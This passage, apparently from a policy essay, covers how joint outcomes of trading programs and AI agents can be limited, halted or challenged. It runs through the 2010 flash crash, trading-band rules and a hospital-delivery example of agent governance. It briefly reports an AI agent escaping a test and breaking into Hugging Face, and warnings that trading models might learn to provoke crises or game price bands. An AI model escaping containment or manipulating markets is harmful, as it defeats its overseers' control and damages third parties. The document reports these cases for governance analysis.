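The petrol price could meet all five conditions. Suppose parliament decided that stations' average margin in any district should stay below 10 cents a litre over a year. The margin in the driver's town is 11 cents, so the competition authority would have to publish a plan within, say, six months. The plan might slow price changes or help a sixth station open. The driver would not have to prove that pricing programs had raised the margin. The authority would still need to find out whether they had, because slowing price changes won't help if the cause is higher wages.

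A limit on filling stations' margins would be harder to agree on than a pollution limit. Doctors can study what nitrogen dioxide does to people's lungs, but no experiment shows how much a filling station ought to earn. Parliament could start from margins in districts where stations clearly compete, and adjust the figure every year for wages and rents. Remote areas would need a higher limit, because a station with few customers has to earn more on each litre. Hayek would object to officials choosing any such number, but his objection is weaker here than against a price cap, because every station could still charge what it liked and the legal duty would fall on the authority.

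This route doesn't suit every outcome. Millions of people now use the same few language models to help write job applications, essays and speeches. Suppose their arguments gradually become more alike, though nobody wants this. Researchers could measure how many phrases a sample of essays has in common, but it isn't clear what number would be too high. People may write similar things because they copied the same bad argument or because they learned the same fact.

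An even bigger obstacle is that no authority is well suited to keeping such a limit. An authority that had to keep opinions varied would need power over what people write or what the models suggest to them, and many people would fear that power more than the sameness. A duty like the one in the Digital Services Act might work better. It could require the firms that build the models to test whether their products make people's writing more alike, publish the results and explain how they intend to respond.

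### Gaming the measure

Once a number has legal consequences, people have a reason to change the number instead of the outcome. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 2016, officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into air monitors to lower the pollution readings. A city can also lower its readings legally by placing a monitor on a quieter street or diverting lorries to roads without monitors.

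The EU's 2024 directive tries to make this harder. If a monitor has recorded pollution over a limit in the past three years, the authority may move it only for special reasons, which it must document. Where pollution exceeds a limit, authorities will also have to use computer models or extra measurements to estimate how it spreads beyond the fixed monitors. According to the text published by EU Monitor, residents and environmental groups also have the right to challenge the number and location of monitors in court. The driver would want a similar right to question how the authority calculates a margin.

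Outcome standards can also expose gaming of other rules. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory test and reduced emissions only while it lasted. The cars passed, but roadside monitors still picked up their exhaust. The readings couldn't identify Volkswagen as the cheat, but they showed that the official test results didn't fully reflect emissions on the road.

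An oil company that owns both a refinery and filling stations could get around a margin limit by charging its stations more for fuel. The profit would then appear at the refinery, and the stations' margin would look modest. The authority would therefore have to compare pump prices with an independent wholesale price.

The limit could raise prices in towns where the margin is well below it. The economists Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango studied American credit cards in the 1980s, when many states capped interest rates. They found that banks often used the cap as a common target and charged it even where competition might have brought rates down. Pricing programs could learn to treat 10 cents the same way, which would raise the margin in towns where it is now 8.5 cents.

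Air quality law partly addresses this. As well as keeping every zone under the limits, states must reduce the population's average exposure to fine particles and nitrogen dioxide by a set percentage, unless that exposure is already low. A law on petrol margins could likewise require a plan whenever the margin in a district rose quickly, even if it was still below 10 cents.

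## Halting or undoing an outcome as it happens

A limit on margins or an air quality plan works over months or years, but stock-trading programs that react to one another can send prices down and back up within twenty minutes. Nobody can hold a hearing in that time, so exchanges decide in advance when trading must stop and which trades they will cancel. These rules resemble the guidelines that Pettit's newspaper editors issue before anyone starts writing. People can argue about the rules beforehand, and a computer or an official then applies them within seconds or hours.

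### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. The timeline below draws on their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) and their final report from that September.

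| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-speed trading programs that bought many of these contracts start selling too, and the futures fall by about 3% |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago futures exchange pauses trading in the contract for five seconds, after which its price begins to rise |
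| 2:47:15 | Shares in Procter & Gamble reach a low 36% below their 2:40 price |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture, for which buyers were offering about $30 seven seconds earlier, trades at one cent |
| 2:57:08 | Sotheby's, normally a share worth about $30, trades at just under $100,000 |
| About 3:00 | Most prices are back near their earlier levels |

The mutual fund's program was set to try to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. But the high-speed programs were selling contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. If such trading raised the volume to 30,000 a minute, the fund's program would try to sell 2,700, even though no new long-term buyers had arrived.

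The trouble spread to shares because other traders buy and sell them to match the futures. Many firms' programs shut down automatically when prices moved too far, which left few serious buyers. Some investors had left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell at any available price once a share falls to a certain level. As these orders kept arriving, the only offers to buy were sometimes "stub quotes", which trading firms had posted at prices such as one cent to satisfy a rule, never expecting anyone to accept them.

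In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". Prosecutors later accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of adding to the pressure with large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing, in 2016, but researchers disagree about how much it contributed. Even if it contributed a lot, neither he nor the mutual fund chose the one-cent price for Accenture shares.

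### Where the exchanges drew the line

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices that differed by at least 60% from the last price at or before 2:40. According to the CFTC and SEC, this voided 20,761 trades in 326 securities. At 2:40 prices, the shares involved were worth $212.4 million. Nasdaq told its members that they could not appeal.

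The exchanges relied on rules about "clearly erroneous" trades, although most of the traders had sent the orders they meant to send and only the resulting prices were absurd. The 60% threshold applied to the outcome, as an air quality limit does, so the exchanges did not have to work out who was at fault.

But the exchanges chose the 60% cutoff only after seeing the damage. When only one or a few stocks trade at odd prices, they usually cancel trades 10% to 20% away from the reference price. On May 6 they let stand about 87,000 sales at prices between 10% and 60% below the 2:40 level, more than four times the number they cancelled. They cancelled no trades in Procter & Gamble, which fell 36%.

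People just inside the line fared especially badly. Suppose two investors each sell 1,000 shares that are worth $40 each at 2:40 and again at 3:00.

| | Sale 59% below | Sale 61% below |
|---|---|---|
| Price received per share | $16.40 | $15.60 |
| Cancelled? | No | Yes |
| Final loss | $23,600 | None |

The investor who got the worse price ends up better off than the one who got the better price. The regulators counted 1,682 sales of the second kind, at 50% to 60% below the 2:40 price, for which the sellers received $8.3 million in total. Since they got at most half of the earlier value, they gave up at least another $8.3 million.

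### Price bands and pauses

The US rules now try to stop such trades from happening. The LULD Plan (short for "limit up, limit down") began as a pilot after the SEC approved it in 2012 and became permanent in 2019. For a large company's share during most of the trading day, it works like this:

1. **Reference price.** A central computer averages the prices of trades over the past five minutes. Suppose the average is $25.
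2. **Band.** The computer sets limits 5% below and above this, at $23.75 and $26.25. Exchanges must prevent trades outside the band.
3. **Limit state.** Sellers become so eager that the lowest asking price falls to $23.75, where they offer 10,000 shares. A 15-second countdown starts. If buyers take all 10,000, or the sellers withdraw, normal trading continues.
4. **Pause.** If any of those shares are still on offer after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the company declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five.

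Smaller companies' shares usually have a band of 10%, and low-priced shares have a wider one. For large companies, the band doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

The band moves with the market, so if trades over the next five minutes average $24.20, the lower limit falls to $22.99. A share can therefore still lose half its value in a day, but only in steps, which gives buyers time to notice that it is cheap. Such a band would not help the driver, because petrol that climbs from 1.60 to 1.75 over several months never moves 5% in five minutes.

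The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) reports 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses per trading day. About nine in ten limit states ended without a pause. This suggests a few seconds are often enough for buyers to appear or sellers to reconsider, though some of those prices would probably have recovered without any rule.

Pauses can also deepen a fall in prices. On August 24, 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held a basket of shares, and traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying the fund when it trades for less. With some of the shares paused, traders couldn't tell what the basket was worth, so some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

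Under a separate market-wide rule, all US share trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% can stop it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Falls of 7% stopped trading four times in March 2020. The 2010 flash crash did not trigger the equivalent rule at the time, because the Dow Jones index fell only about 9% and the lowest threshold was 10%.

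### Knight Capital's mistake

In 2012 Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, made a large number of trades by mistake, and most of them stood. The firm had installed new software but left an old, unused program on one of its servers, and on the morning of August 1 the old program started trading. City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports that Knight sent four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and traded more than 397 million shares.

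After the flash crash, exchanges replaced some of their discretion to cancel trades with fixed thresholds. When an event affected more than 20 securities, they would generally cancel only trades at least 30% away from the reference price. Knight's program disturbed about 150 stocks, but only six had trades that far from it. Early reports had suggested that exchanges would cancel a large share of Knight's trades, according to Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error*.

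Knight lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy, while other traders kept their gains. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million in exchange for most of the company. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it lacked adequate safeguards. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under a rule on firms' access to markets.

The exchanges' refusal to help Knight after its mistake makes sense, even though in 2010 they had helped traders who had made no mistake. Their test was whether a price was so far off that nobody could reasonably rely on it, and a price 5% too high did not meet it. If they had cancelled all of Knight's trades, traders who had sold to it in good faith would have paid for its carelessness.

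### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Crypto exchanges let people make large bets with little money. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 to bet $10,000 on a coin's price rising. A fall of 10% would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange's software sells, or "liquidates", the position shortly before that point. The sale pushes the price down a little further, which can trigger the next trader's liquidation and start a cascade. Nobody chooses the cascade, even though each trader accepts the rule and the exchange applies it correctly.

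On October 10, 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices dropped. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions in about a day. No rule paused trading across the crypto exchanges, whereas the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan can pause trading in a share across all U.S. stock exchanges.

Part of the damage on Binance, the largest exchange, came from how it measured prices. Some traders had put up USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, as security for their bets. USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying close to a dollar on some other markets. Binance valued the security at its own price, so its software liquidated the positions of traders who would have had enough security at those other markets' prices.

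Binance paid about $283 million to customers who had used USDe or either of two similar tokens as collateral and lost money during a 40-minute window. For those whose positions it had liquidated, it based the payment on the difference between the liquidation price and the market price at midnight. It later announced a further $400 million in vouchers and loans for people and firms hit by the crash more generally, but denied liability for their losses. No settled rule entitled customers to these payments, and Binance decided after the event who would receive them, how much and for which minutes.

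Some exchanges had a rule that let them close customers' winning positions if a losing trader's money did not cover the loss and the exchange's reserve ran short. Hyperliquid and several others did this on October 10. Someone who owned a coin and had bet against it as insurance could lose that protection while the coin was still falling.

| | Flash crash, 2010 | Knight Capital, 2012 | Crypto liquidations, 2025 |
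|---|---|---|---|
| Who got relief? | Traders on the losing side of trades at least 60% off | Knight, for trades in six shares | Binance customers who had used certain tokens as security, and later some others |
| Who paid for it? | Those on the other side, who lost their gains | Those on the other side | Binance |
| Under what rule? | An existing power to cancel, with a line drawn afterwards | A 30% threshold set beforehand | None that customers could enforce |

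### Finality against correction

Cancelling a trade helps one party at the other's expense. Suppose a buyer in 2010 bought 1,000 of the shares in the earlier example at $15.60 and resold them for $30 a few minutes later. The exchange cancels the purchase but not the resale, because $30 was only 25% below the 2:40 price. The buyer still has to deliver 1,000 shares and must now buy them at $40, which turns an apparent profit of $14,400 into a loss of $10,000.

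The fear that exchanges will cancel trades can make a crash worse. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators' list of what firms considered when deciding whether to resume trading after their programs had shut down, which included the possibility of cancelled trades. A firm that buys during a panic helps to end it, but it has less reason to buy if it may have to give up its gains and keep its losses.

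Letting trades stand also encourages care. Knight's near-collapse gave every trading firm a reason to check its old software, and a firm that expected the exchange to undo its mistakes would check less. This argument is much weaker for an investor who left a stop-loss order and went to work. The investor could perhaps have set a minimum price, but could do nothing about the stub quotes.

An exchange can reduce the conflict by announcing its threshold in advance, as the American exchanges did after 2010, so that buyers know which trades will stand. It can also adjust the price of a trade instead of cancelling it, as some futures exchanges do. With the 60% threshold, the investor who sold at $15.60 would then receive $16 a share, slightly less than the one who sold at $16.40. This removes the large gap between sellers on either side of the threshold, but both investors would still lose more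 than $23,000 unless the exchange also moved the threshold much closer to the earlier price.

Price bands are better than either, because they prevent a trade before anyone has relied on it. But an investor who urgently needs cash cannot sell during a pause, and if bad news justifies the lower price, the pause only delays the fall.

### The rush before a halt

People who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that this can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely. This is often called the magnet effect.

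Trading halts may have worsened a fall in Chinese share prices in January 2016. Under a new rule, a 5% fall in a leading share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The index hit both limits on January 4, the rule's first day. On January 7 it hit both within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended the rule that night. The limits were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second. But bad economic news was also driving prices down, so the rule was not the only cause.

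The American bands probably create less of a rush, because a seller who misses the chance usually waits five minutes instead of a day. An exchange can also keep its thresholds secret, as Germany's Xetra has traditionally done. Secrecy makes it harder for traders to rush to trade before a threshold is reached, but it also hinders anyone who wants to object that the thresholds are set at the wrong levels.

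### When agents deal across many venues

Stock exchanges can halt or undo an outcome that traders jointly produce because four conditions hold: one set of rules covers every venue, recent trades supply a reference price, cancelling trades stays practical for a short period, and traders have accepted the rules in advance. AI agents that buy and sell across many platforms would weaken all four conditions, some more than others.

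Trading can be halted without passing through one place, but all the venues must stop together under the same rules. American shares trade on 17 exchanges and many private venues. In 2010 the venues did not stop together. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, and CME Group, which runs the Chicago futures exchange, noted that their prices kept falling as orders went to other venues. The regulators were less sure that the slowdown had made things worse. Today every venue has to respect the same price bands, including those that SEC documents describe as run by exchanges' members. No comparable rule applies to the world's crypto exchanges or to online marketplaces where agents might buy computing power or advertising. Platforms for AI agents could build in their own halts and rollbacks, but an agent that finds one platform closed can try another within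 milliseconds.

A five-minute average works as a reference price only if people trade the same thing every few seconds. The exchanges have had to deal with this as they extend share trading through the night, when there are few buyers. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes price bands for overnight trading that are due to start on December 6, 2026. They use two fixed prices, the day's official close and the last full-sized trade by 7:45 p.m., and run from 20% below the lower price to 20% above the higher one. If a share closes at $50 and that last trade is at $48, it can trade overnight between $38.40 and $60. Trading does not pause automatically, but the exchange that lists the share can halt it until the night session ends. Nasdaq will also keep its power to cancel overnight trades, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The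 Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026).

This approach could suit agents that trade standard goods only a few times a day. It would not help with a one-off contract between two agents, such as one to deliver a particular machine part by Tuesday, because there may be no earlier price for the same thing.

It may be possible to undo a deal only for a short time. In 2010 the exchanges cancelled trades the same evening, when buyers and sellers still had three working days to exchange shares for money. An agent may pay for goods at once and use them in another deal a second later. Cancelling the first deal would leave someone further down the chain with an obligation they can't meet, like a buyer who has already resold shares when the original purchase is cancelled. If the agent paid in cryptocurrency, nobody may be able to reverse the payment.

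Brokers accept an exchange's rules in advance, when they become members, and this binds their customers too. An agent that uses ten platforms may act under ten sets of terms, some of which make every sale final. With no common rule to follow, Binance chose to compensate its own customers, which it had enough money to do, while people who lost money on other exchanges depended on what those exchanges decided.

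Agents could also make the rush before a halt worse. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that many firms relying on similar AI models might take similar positions and sell at the same time in a crisis. It also warned that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. A program could similarly learn where a published price band is and sell just before other programs reach it. Regulators can test for this by running trading programs together in a simulated market and moving the band between runs.

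## Designing systems of AI agents so that their joint outcomes can be challenged

AI agents from different firms often interact without shared rules like those of a stock exchange, so whoever runs or regulates the place where they interact has to set up a way to challenge outcomes before the agents start. Afterwards, it is too late to record what the agents did, and firms that benefit from the outcome have little reason to agree on an arbitrator.

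### A hospital delivery that nobody delayed

Suppose lorries unload a city's goods at one depot. Every morning the depot company's agent gives out 40 unloading slots, first come, first served. Three large hauliers need ten slots each, and a small courier needs four for hospital supplies. The hospital's purchasing agent orders only when stocks run low, so the courier's agent can't book before the previous evening.

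The hauliers have told their agents to keep lorries from queuing. Cancelling is free, so each agent books one spare slot in case a lorry runs late. Together they hold 33 slots, which leaves enough for the courier. But on a few busy mornings a late lorry finds no free slot, so the agents start booking two spares each, and later three. They now hold 39 slots and the courier gets one. Its other three loads wait about six hours for an afternoon slot, while nine morning slots go unused because the agents cancel them at the last minute.

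No agent has broken its instructions, but dialysis filters reach a hospital too late for that day's patients. The hospital pharmacist, who is the first to notice, rings the supplier, which can prove that the goods left on time. The courier tells her that the depot was full, and the depot company says it gave out slots in the order that agents asked for them. The three hauliers have no contract with the hospital, and none of them can see how many spare slots the other two hold. A patient who missed her dialysis has probably never heard of the depot. The hospital can keep more stock, but it can't change the booking rules.

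Technical standards for agents don't yet settle who gets a resource when many agents want it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists standards that let an agent reach a resource, pay for it and prove its identity, but marks the question of allocation "Not yet answered".

### The Australian framework

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute prepared a framework for Australia's AI Safety Institute in August 2026. It sorts systems of AI agents by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in them.

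| Tier | Who sets the rules | What people can do about a joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, which governs every agent | Log, test and stop the whole system |
| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a mediator such as a marketplace | Require shared records, joint tests and a dispute procedure |
| Open environment | Nobody | Protect their own agents and rely on voluntary standards |

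An organisation's tier depends on where it uses its agents, not on how capable they are. An organisation can also change tier without noticing. For instance, a firm may build a customer-service agent to deal with people, and customers may then send their own agents to deal with it.

The depot belongs to the middle tier. Reid and colleagues divide the rules of such a system into an agreement, which binds the firms, and shared infrastructure, which the agents use. For the depot, the agreement would be its terms of use, and the infrastructure would be its booking software.

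The framework gives three reasons why investigators may fail to establish which agent caused a failure. The record may be incomplete, it may be complete but leave the decisive step unclear, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Better records help with the first two problems. In the third case, which the framework calls diffuse causation, investigators can only attribute the harm to all the participating agents together. The hospital's delay is an example, so the pharmacist needs records mainly to find a rule that somebody could change.

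Reid and colleagues write mostly for organisations that use agents, and they leave policy recommendations to others. Their dispute clauses name arbitrators, standards of evidence and periods for cancelling a deal, but these clauses bind only the participants, which leaves out the patient. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found the same gap in practice. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 of the artefacts it examined, but those people rarely got notice, standing, a reference number for the agent's action or a way to challenge it. Operators therefore have to deliberately add a way for outsiders to bring a challenge.

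### What the operator has to set up

| Provision | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers that tie agents to owners | Checking owners and withdrawing old identifiers | Many agents trace back to a few owners, or to none |
| Records that investigators can join | Common formats, storage and protection of secrets | Nobody can match one firm's entries with another's |
| Measures of joint outcomes | Collecting data from people outside the system | The figures stay good while complaints rise |
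| A named operator who must answer | Staff time and legal exposure | Replies send people to somebody else |
| A complaint channel for outsiders | Sorting real complaints from false ones | Only the participating firms use it |
| Power to pause, reroute or compensate | Interrupted business and a source of money | The operator never uses it, or uses it only for members |

#### Identifiers

A platform can give every agent an identifier and record its owner. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identifier for each running copy, because two copies of the same agent may do different things. In an open environment, agents can carry credentials under a voluntary standard, but no widely trusted body issues them yet. The closest model for such a body is Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates for websites. Credentials are also hard to withdraw without a central provider, so current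 systems make them expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

Without such checks, one owner can pose as many people. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. An operator who counted complaints or recommendations there would learn little about how many people were behind them.

Another option is to trace an agent only after it has caused trouble. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, point out that the evidence is usually split between the victim, who sees what the agent did but not whose it is, and the company that supplies its language model, which has the owner's account but doesn't know about the harm. When an OpenAI agent escaped from a test in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack.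 OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its test, but investigators identified the source only when the two inquiries connected.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect them sooner:

1. An authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team, places an unusual reference code where the agent will read it, for instance in a reply to its message.
2. The agent passes the code to its language model as part of the text it is processing.
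3. The body asks companies that supply models to search their logs for the code within a narrow period.
4. The company that finds it identifies the account, and can warn the owner or suspend the agent.

Most owners would never have to register. But the method can't trace an agent whose owner runs the model on their own computers, and ordinary processing, such as turning speech into text, can garble the code. It is suited to tracing a single runaway agent, such as one that swamps a website with price checks. At the depot, where every haulier already has an account, it is simpler to put identifiers in the booking system.

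#### Records that fit together

The operator can keep one log for all the firms, which is easy to search but puts all their secrets in one place. Reid and colleagues also describe a version in which each firm records what its own agents did and signs the record cryptographically, and a shared identity system lets investigators combine the records. The signature stops a firm from changing its account later, but it does not prove that the recorded actions took place.

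Joining records also requires a common vocabulary. In one of the framework's examples, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent exchange an order for a quantity of 18 with the date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags of coffee on March 7, but the supplier understands 18 crates on July 3. At the depot, a "cancelled" slot might be one that another lorry took or one that stood empty. An operator can test the records each month by asking someone to reconstruct a few finished deliveries from them.

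The agreement should also specify who must hand over the records. In the Workday case, the applicants failed to get hiring data partly because the company's contract gave the data to its customers.

#### Measures of joint outcomes

A complaint channel is useless to people who don't know they have lost anything. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. Each person had $100 to spend and told an agent beforehand what they wanted, but nobody could step in once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

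Anthropic also ran three trial versions of the market, and in two of them it randomly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about an eighth of the average price. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when the stronger model was selling it and $38 when the weaker one was. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was the fairest score. The participants were volunteers from one company, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other markets. But they could not have complained about a disadvantage they didn't see, and Anthropic found it only by comparing several versions of the market.

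Simulations suggest what else to measure. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found that agents traded more often than people had in similar experiments, but concentrated their trade on far fewer sellers. *Diagon* (2026), a test market in which agents hire one another, tracks how unevenly trade is spread, how many pairs trade and how concentrated the market is. A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the sellers' market shares. Four equal sellers give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, while one seller with 70% and three with 10% give 0.52. *Diagon* also tests whether agents favour their own model family when they know whom they are dealing with.

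*When Agents Shop for You* (2026) reviews other simulations in which agents overspent or struck unreasonable deals. However, short simulations can miss gradual changes. The hauliers' agents came to book so many spares by learning from repeated dealings, which agents in the *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) experiments could not do.

Averages can hide the harm too. The hospital's four loads are delayed by an average of four and a half hours, but if all the hauliers' loads arrive on time, the average across the depot's 34 loads is about half an hour. The depot should therefore measure delays separately for each kind of recipient.

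#### Somebody who must answer outsiders

The operator could be the platform's owner, a body that the participating firms set up together, or a public authority. The owner can usually act fastest but may profit from the outcome. At the depot, the company is the obvious choice because it sets the booking rules.

Naming an operator also gives people a decision to contest. In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) describe an appeal as a structured exchange of arguments. A representative defends the system's decision, and the affected person can dispute the facts the system used, the rule it applied or the result. If the person disputes a premise, the representative must support it with a further argument. The exchange ends when one side cannot give a strong enough reply.

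This model assumes that someone made a decision they can be asked to defend, but no one decided on the hospital's delay. If the depot company must answer every complaint, though, its refusal to change the rules is a decision. The company might argue that first come, first served treats everyone alike. The pharmacist could reply that the courier can't book until the evening, when the slots have gone.

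Outsiders also need a reference number to quote. The depot could print one on every delivery note, so that the pharmacist can complain without knowing which agents were involved. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises the problem of floods of false reports and the question of whether people should have to prove that they are human before filing one. This requirement would keep out fake complaints, but it would also keep out a genuine one from a hospital's agent. The depot could accept complaints from agents of registered organisations and limit how many each can file.

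#### Powers to change the outcome

Shutting the whole depot would delay the hospital's supplies even more, so the operator needs milder powers. Reid and colleagues suggest responses ranging from limits on how often agents may act to a general pause. They cite Tomašev and colleagues for prices, quotas and rationing of shared resources, and Hadfield and Koh for compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect in the market.

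A delay can also give people time to catch mistakes. In another of the framework's examples, a buyer cuts an agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to pay more than the new limit allows. A cooling-off period would let the buyer stop the purchase.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* also proposes rollbacks, which are ways to undo an agent's actions and to ask someone to undo them. A rollback can return a payment but can't restore a missed dialysis session, for which the operator can only offer compensation. Reid and colleagues note that it is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have for a halt that stopped business on many platforms at once.

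### An experiment with automatic intervention

Software could perhaps use some of these powers by itself. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) tested this on simulated groups of simple programs that learn by trial and error. A violation meant taking too much of a limited shared resource in one game and paying too little into a common fund in the other.

The accountability software recorded the agents' actions and checked for a change in the pattern. It then estimated which agents had contributed most, and either reduced their rewards or changed how they chose actions. Alqithami ran 87,480 simulations with 10, 50 or 100 agents. Violations fell in 96% of the 324 settings, typically by about 12%, and the agents' total rewards hardly changed. The table gives the violation rates for a standard version of the resource game.

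| Number of agents | No accountability software | With the software | Fixed cap on what agents could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 41% | 0% |
| 50 | 75% | 63% | 0% |
| 100 | 71% | 63% | 0% |

In a smaller set of runs with 500 agents, the software cut violations by only 1.5%, or by 4.1% when one agent in 20 was a saboteur.

The fixed cap did better at every size and also produced higher total rewards and a more equal division of the resource. An operator who knows which behaviour is harmful should therefore forbid it. Monitoring is more valuable when nobody knows in advance what to forbid, but the experiments did not test this, because Alqithami had defined the violations beforehand.

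Almost all of the effect came from altering how the agents chose their actions. Detection alone changed nothing, and neither did reducing rewards, although the paper's conclusion calls reducing rewards sufficient. This matters for the depot because hauliers may accept a fee but are much less likely to let the depot company rewrite their agents.

When saboteurs made up 10% of the agents, the software ranked a saboteur as the top suspect 97% of the time, provided it could produce a score. Across all the runs with saboteurs, it typically raised the alarm 71 steps after the sabotage began. But Alqithami had planted the saboteurs, so there were culprits to find. The depot has no saboteur, and a ranking of suspects there might single out the haulier with the most lorries.

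Simulated agents also can't withhold records, hire lawyers or leave for another depot. The experiments used a plain event log instead of the tamper-proof one in the design, so they don't show how well rival firms could run a tamper-proof log together.

### Agents that give and demand accounts

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, propose that agents themselves should explain what they did, answer questions about it and accept a judgment, and that they could demand the same of other agents. The judgment might require someone to correct a failure, pay compensation, accept a penalty or change a rule to keep the failure from recurring. An agent that expected questions could also decide in advance which records to keep.

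An imaginary earthquake illustrates this. A robot carrying supplies takes a longer route to let a rescue robot work, meets an obstacle that is not on its map, and arrives hours late. By then the wounded are in worse condition. The human operator asks why the supplies were late. The supply robot explains that the rescue robot was in its way, and the rescue robot says it was on an urgent rescue. The operator accepts both answers and asks why the supply robot didn't request a new map. It answers that its rules allow this only if the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old.

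The operator can act without finding a culprit. She cuts the limit for maps to one hour, tells the mapping drones to fly more often and sends a large drone with the missing supplies. But she postpones maintenance to make time for the extra flights, and a few days later several drones stop working. Her supervisor then holds her to account and requires operators to consult a technician before they reduce maintenance. Any remedy for a joint outcome can have side effects like this, so somebody should review it after a few weeks.

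All these robots answer to one person, which makes their case easier than the depot's, where a haulier's agent may have instructions to keep its reasons confidential. Reid and colleagues also warn that the reasoning a language model writes down may not match what drives its actions, so investigators should check an agent's account against the records. They add that dismissal and liability don't deter an agent, so any penalty for a false account has to fall on its owner.

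Even so, such exchanges could save time. The courier's agent could ask why it was refused a slot, learn within seconds that three firms held 39 of the 40, and report this to a person at the hospital that evening.

### The hospital delivery with these provisions

If the depot company had written the provisions into its terms of use, it would have counted unused slots every morning and seen them rise from three to six. At that point, 36 slots would have been taken and the courier would still have got its four, so the company could have acted before any patient missed treatment.

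If it didn't, the pharmacist would enter the number on her delivery note and describe the delay. Her complaint would go to a named manager, who would have to reply within a day. The manager could immediately reserve four morning slots for hospital goods, leaving the hauliers 36 for their 30 loads. The manager could also use the identifiers to see which firms held the other bookings, and the joined records to see that nine slots a morning went to waste.

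The manager could then charge 40 euros for each late cancellation. Suppose a lorry without a slot costs its owner 200 euros. If a haulier needs its first spare on 30% of mornings, that spare saves 60 euros on average and costs 28 in fees, so its agent keeps booking it. If the haulier needs a second spare on only 10% of mornings, the second spare saves 20 euros on average and costs 36, so the agent stops booking it. The hauliers would return to one spare each and together pay about 84 euros a morning in fees, which could go towards emergency deliveries or compensation.

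The manager would have to check that hauliers don't label ordinary goods as hospital supplies, perhaps by asking for the hospital's order number. If the manager refused to act, the pharmacist could go to an arbitrator named in the terms. The patient could use the same channel, though she would probably have to go to court to win damages for any injury.

### Secrets in shared records

Joined records could expose a haulier's customers and volumes, and a hospital's orders might reveal information about its patients. Firms can limit this by keeping their own records and giving the operator only a digest of each one, a short code calculated from the record that no longer matches if anyone alters it. After a complaint, an investigator would open only the relevant parts. Alqithami suggests replacing names with pseudonyms and having a separate party hold the key. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025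 trial in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

Digests alone would not be enough for the depot, because the manager needs current totals to notice that spare bookings are rising. But the hauliers should not see one another's live bookings, since pooled data can help competitors coordinate, as prosecutors alleged in the RealPage case. The depot could publish totals a few weeks late and let only the manager and an auditor see the details. Some claims of secrecy are also weak, since a haulier loses almost nothing if an investigator learns how many slots it cancelled.

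### Power over the common layer

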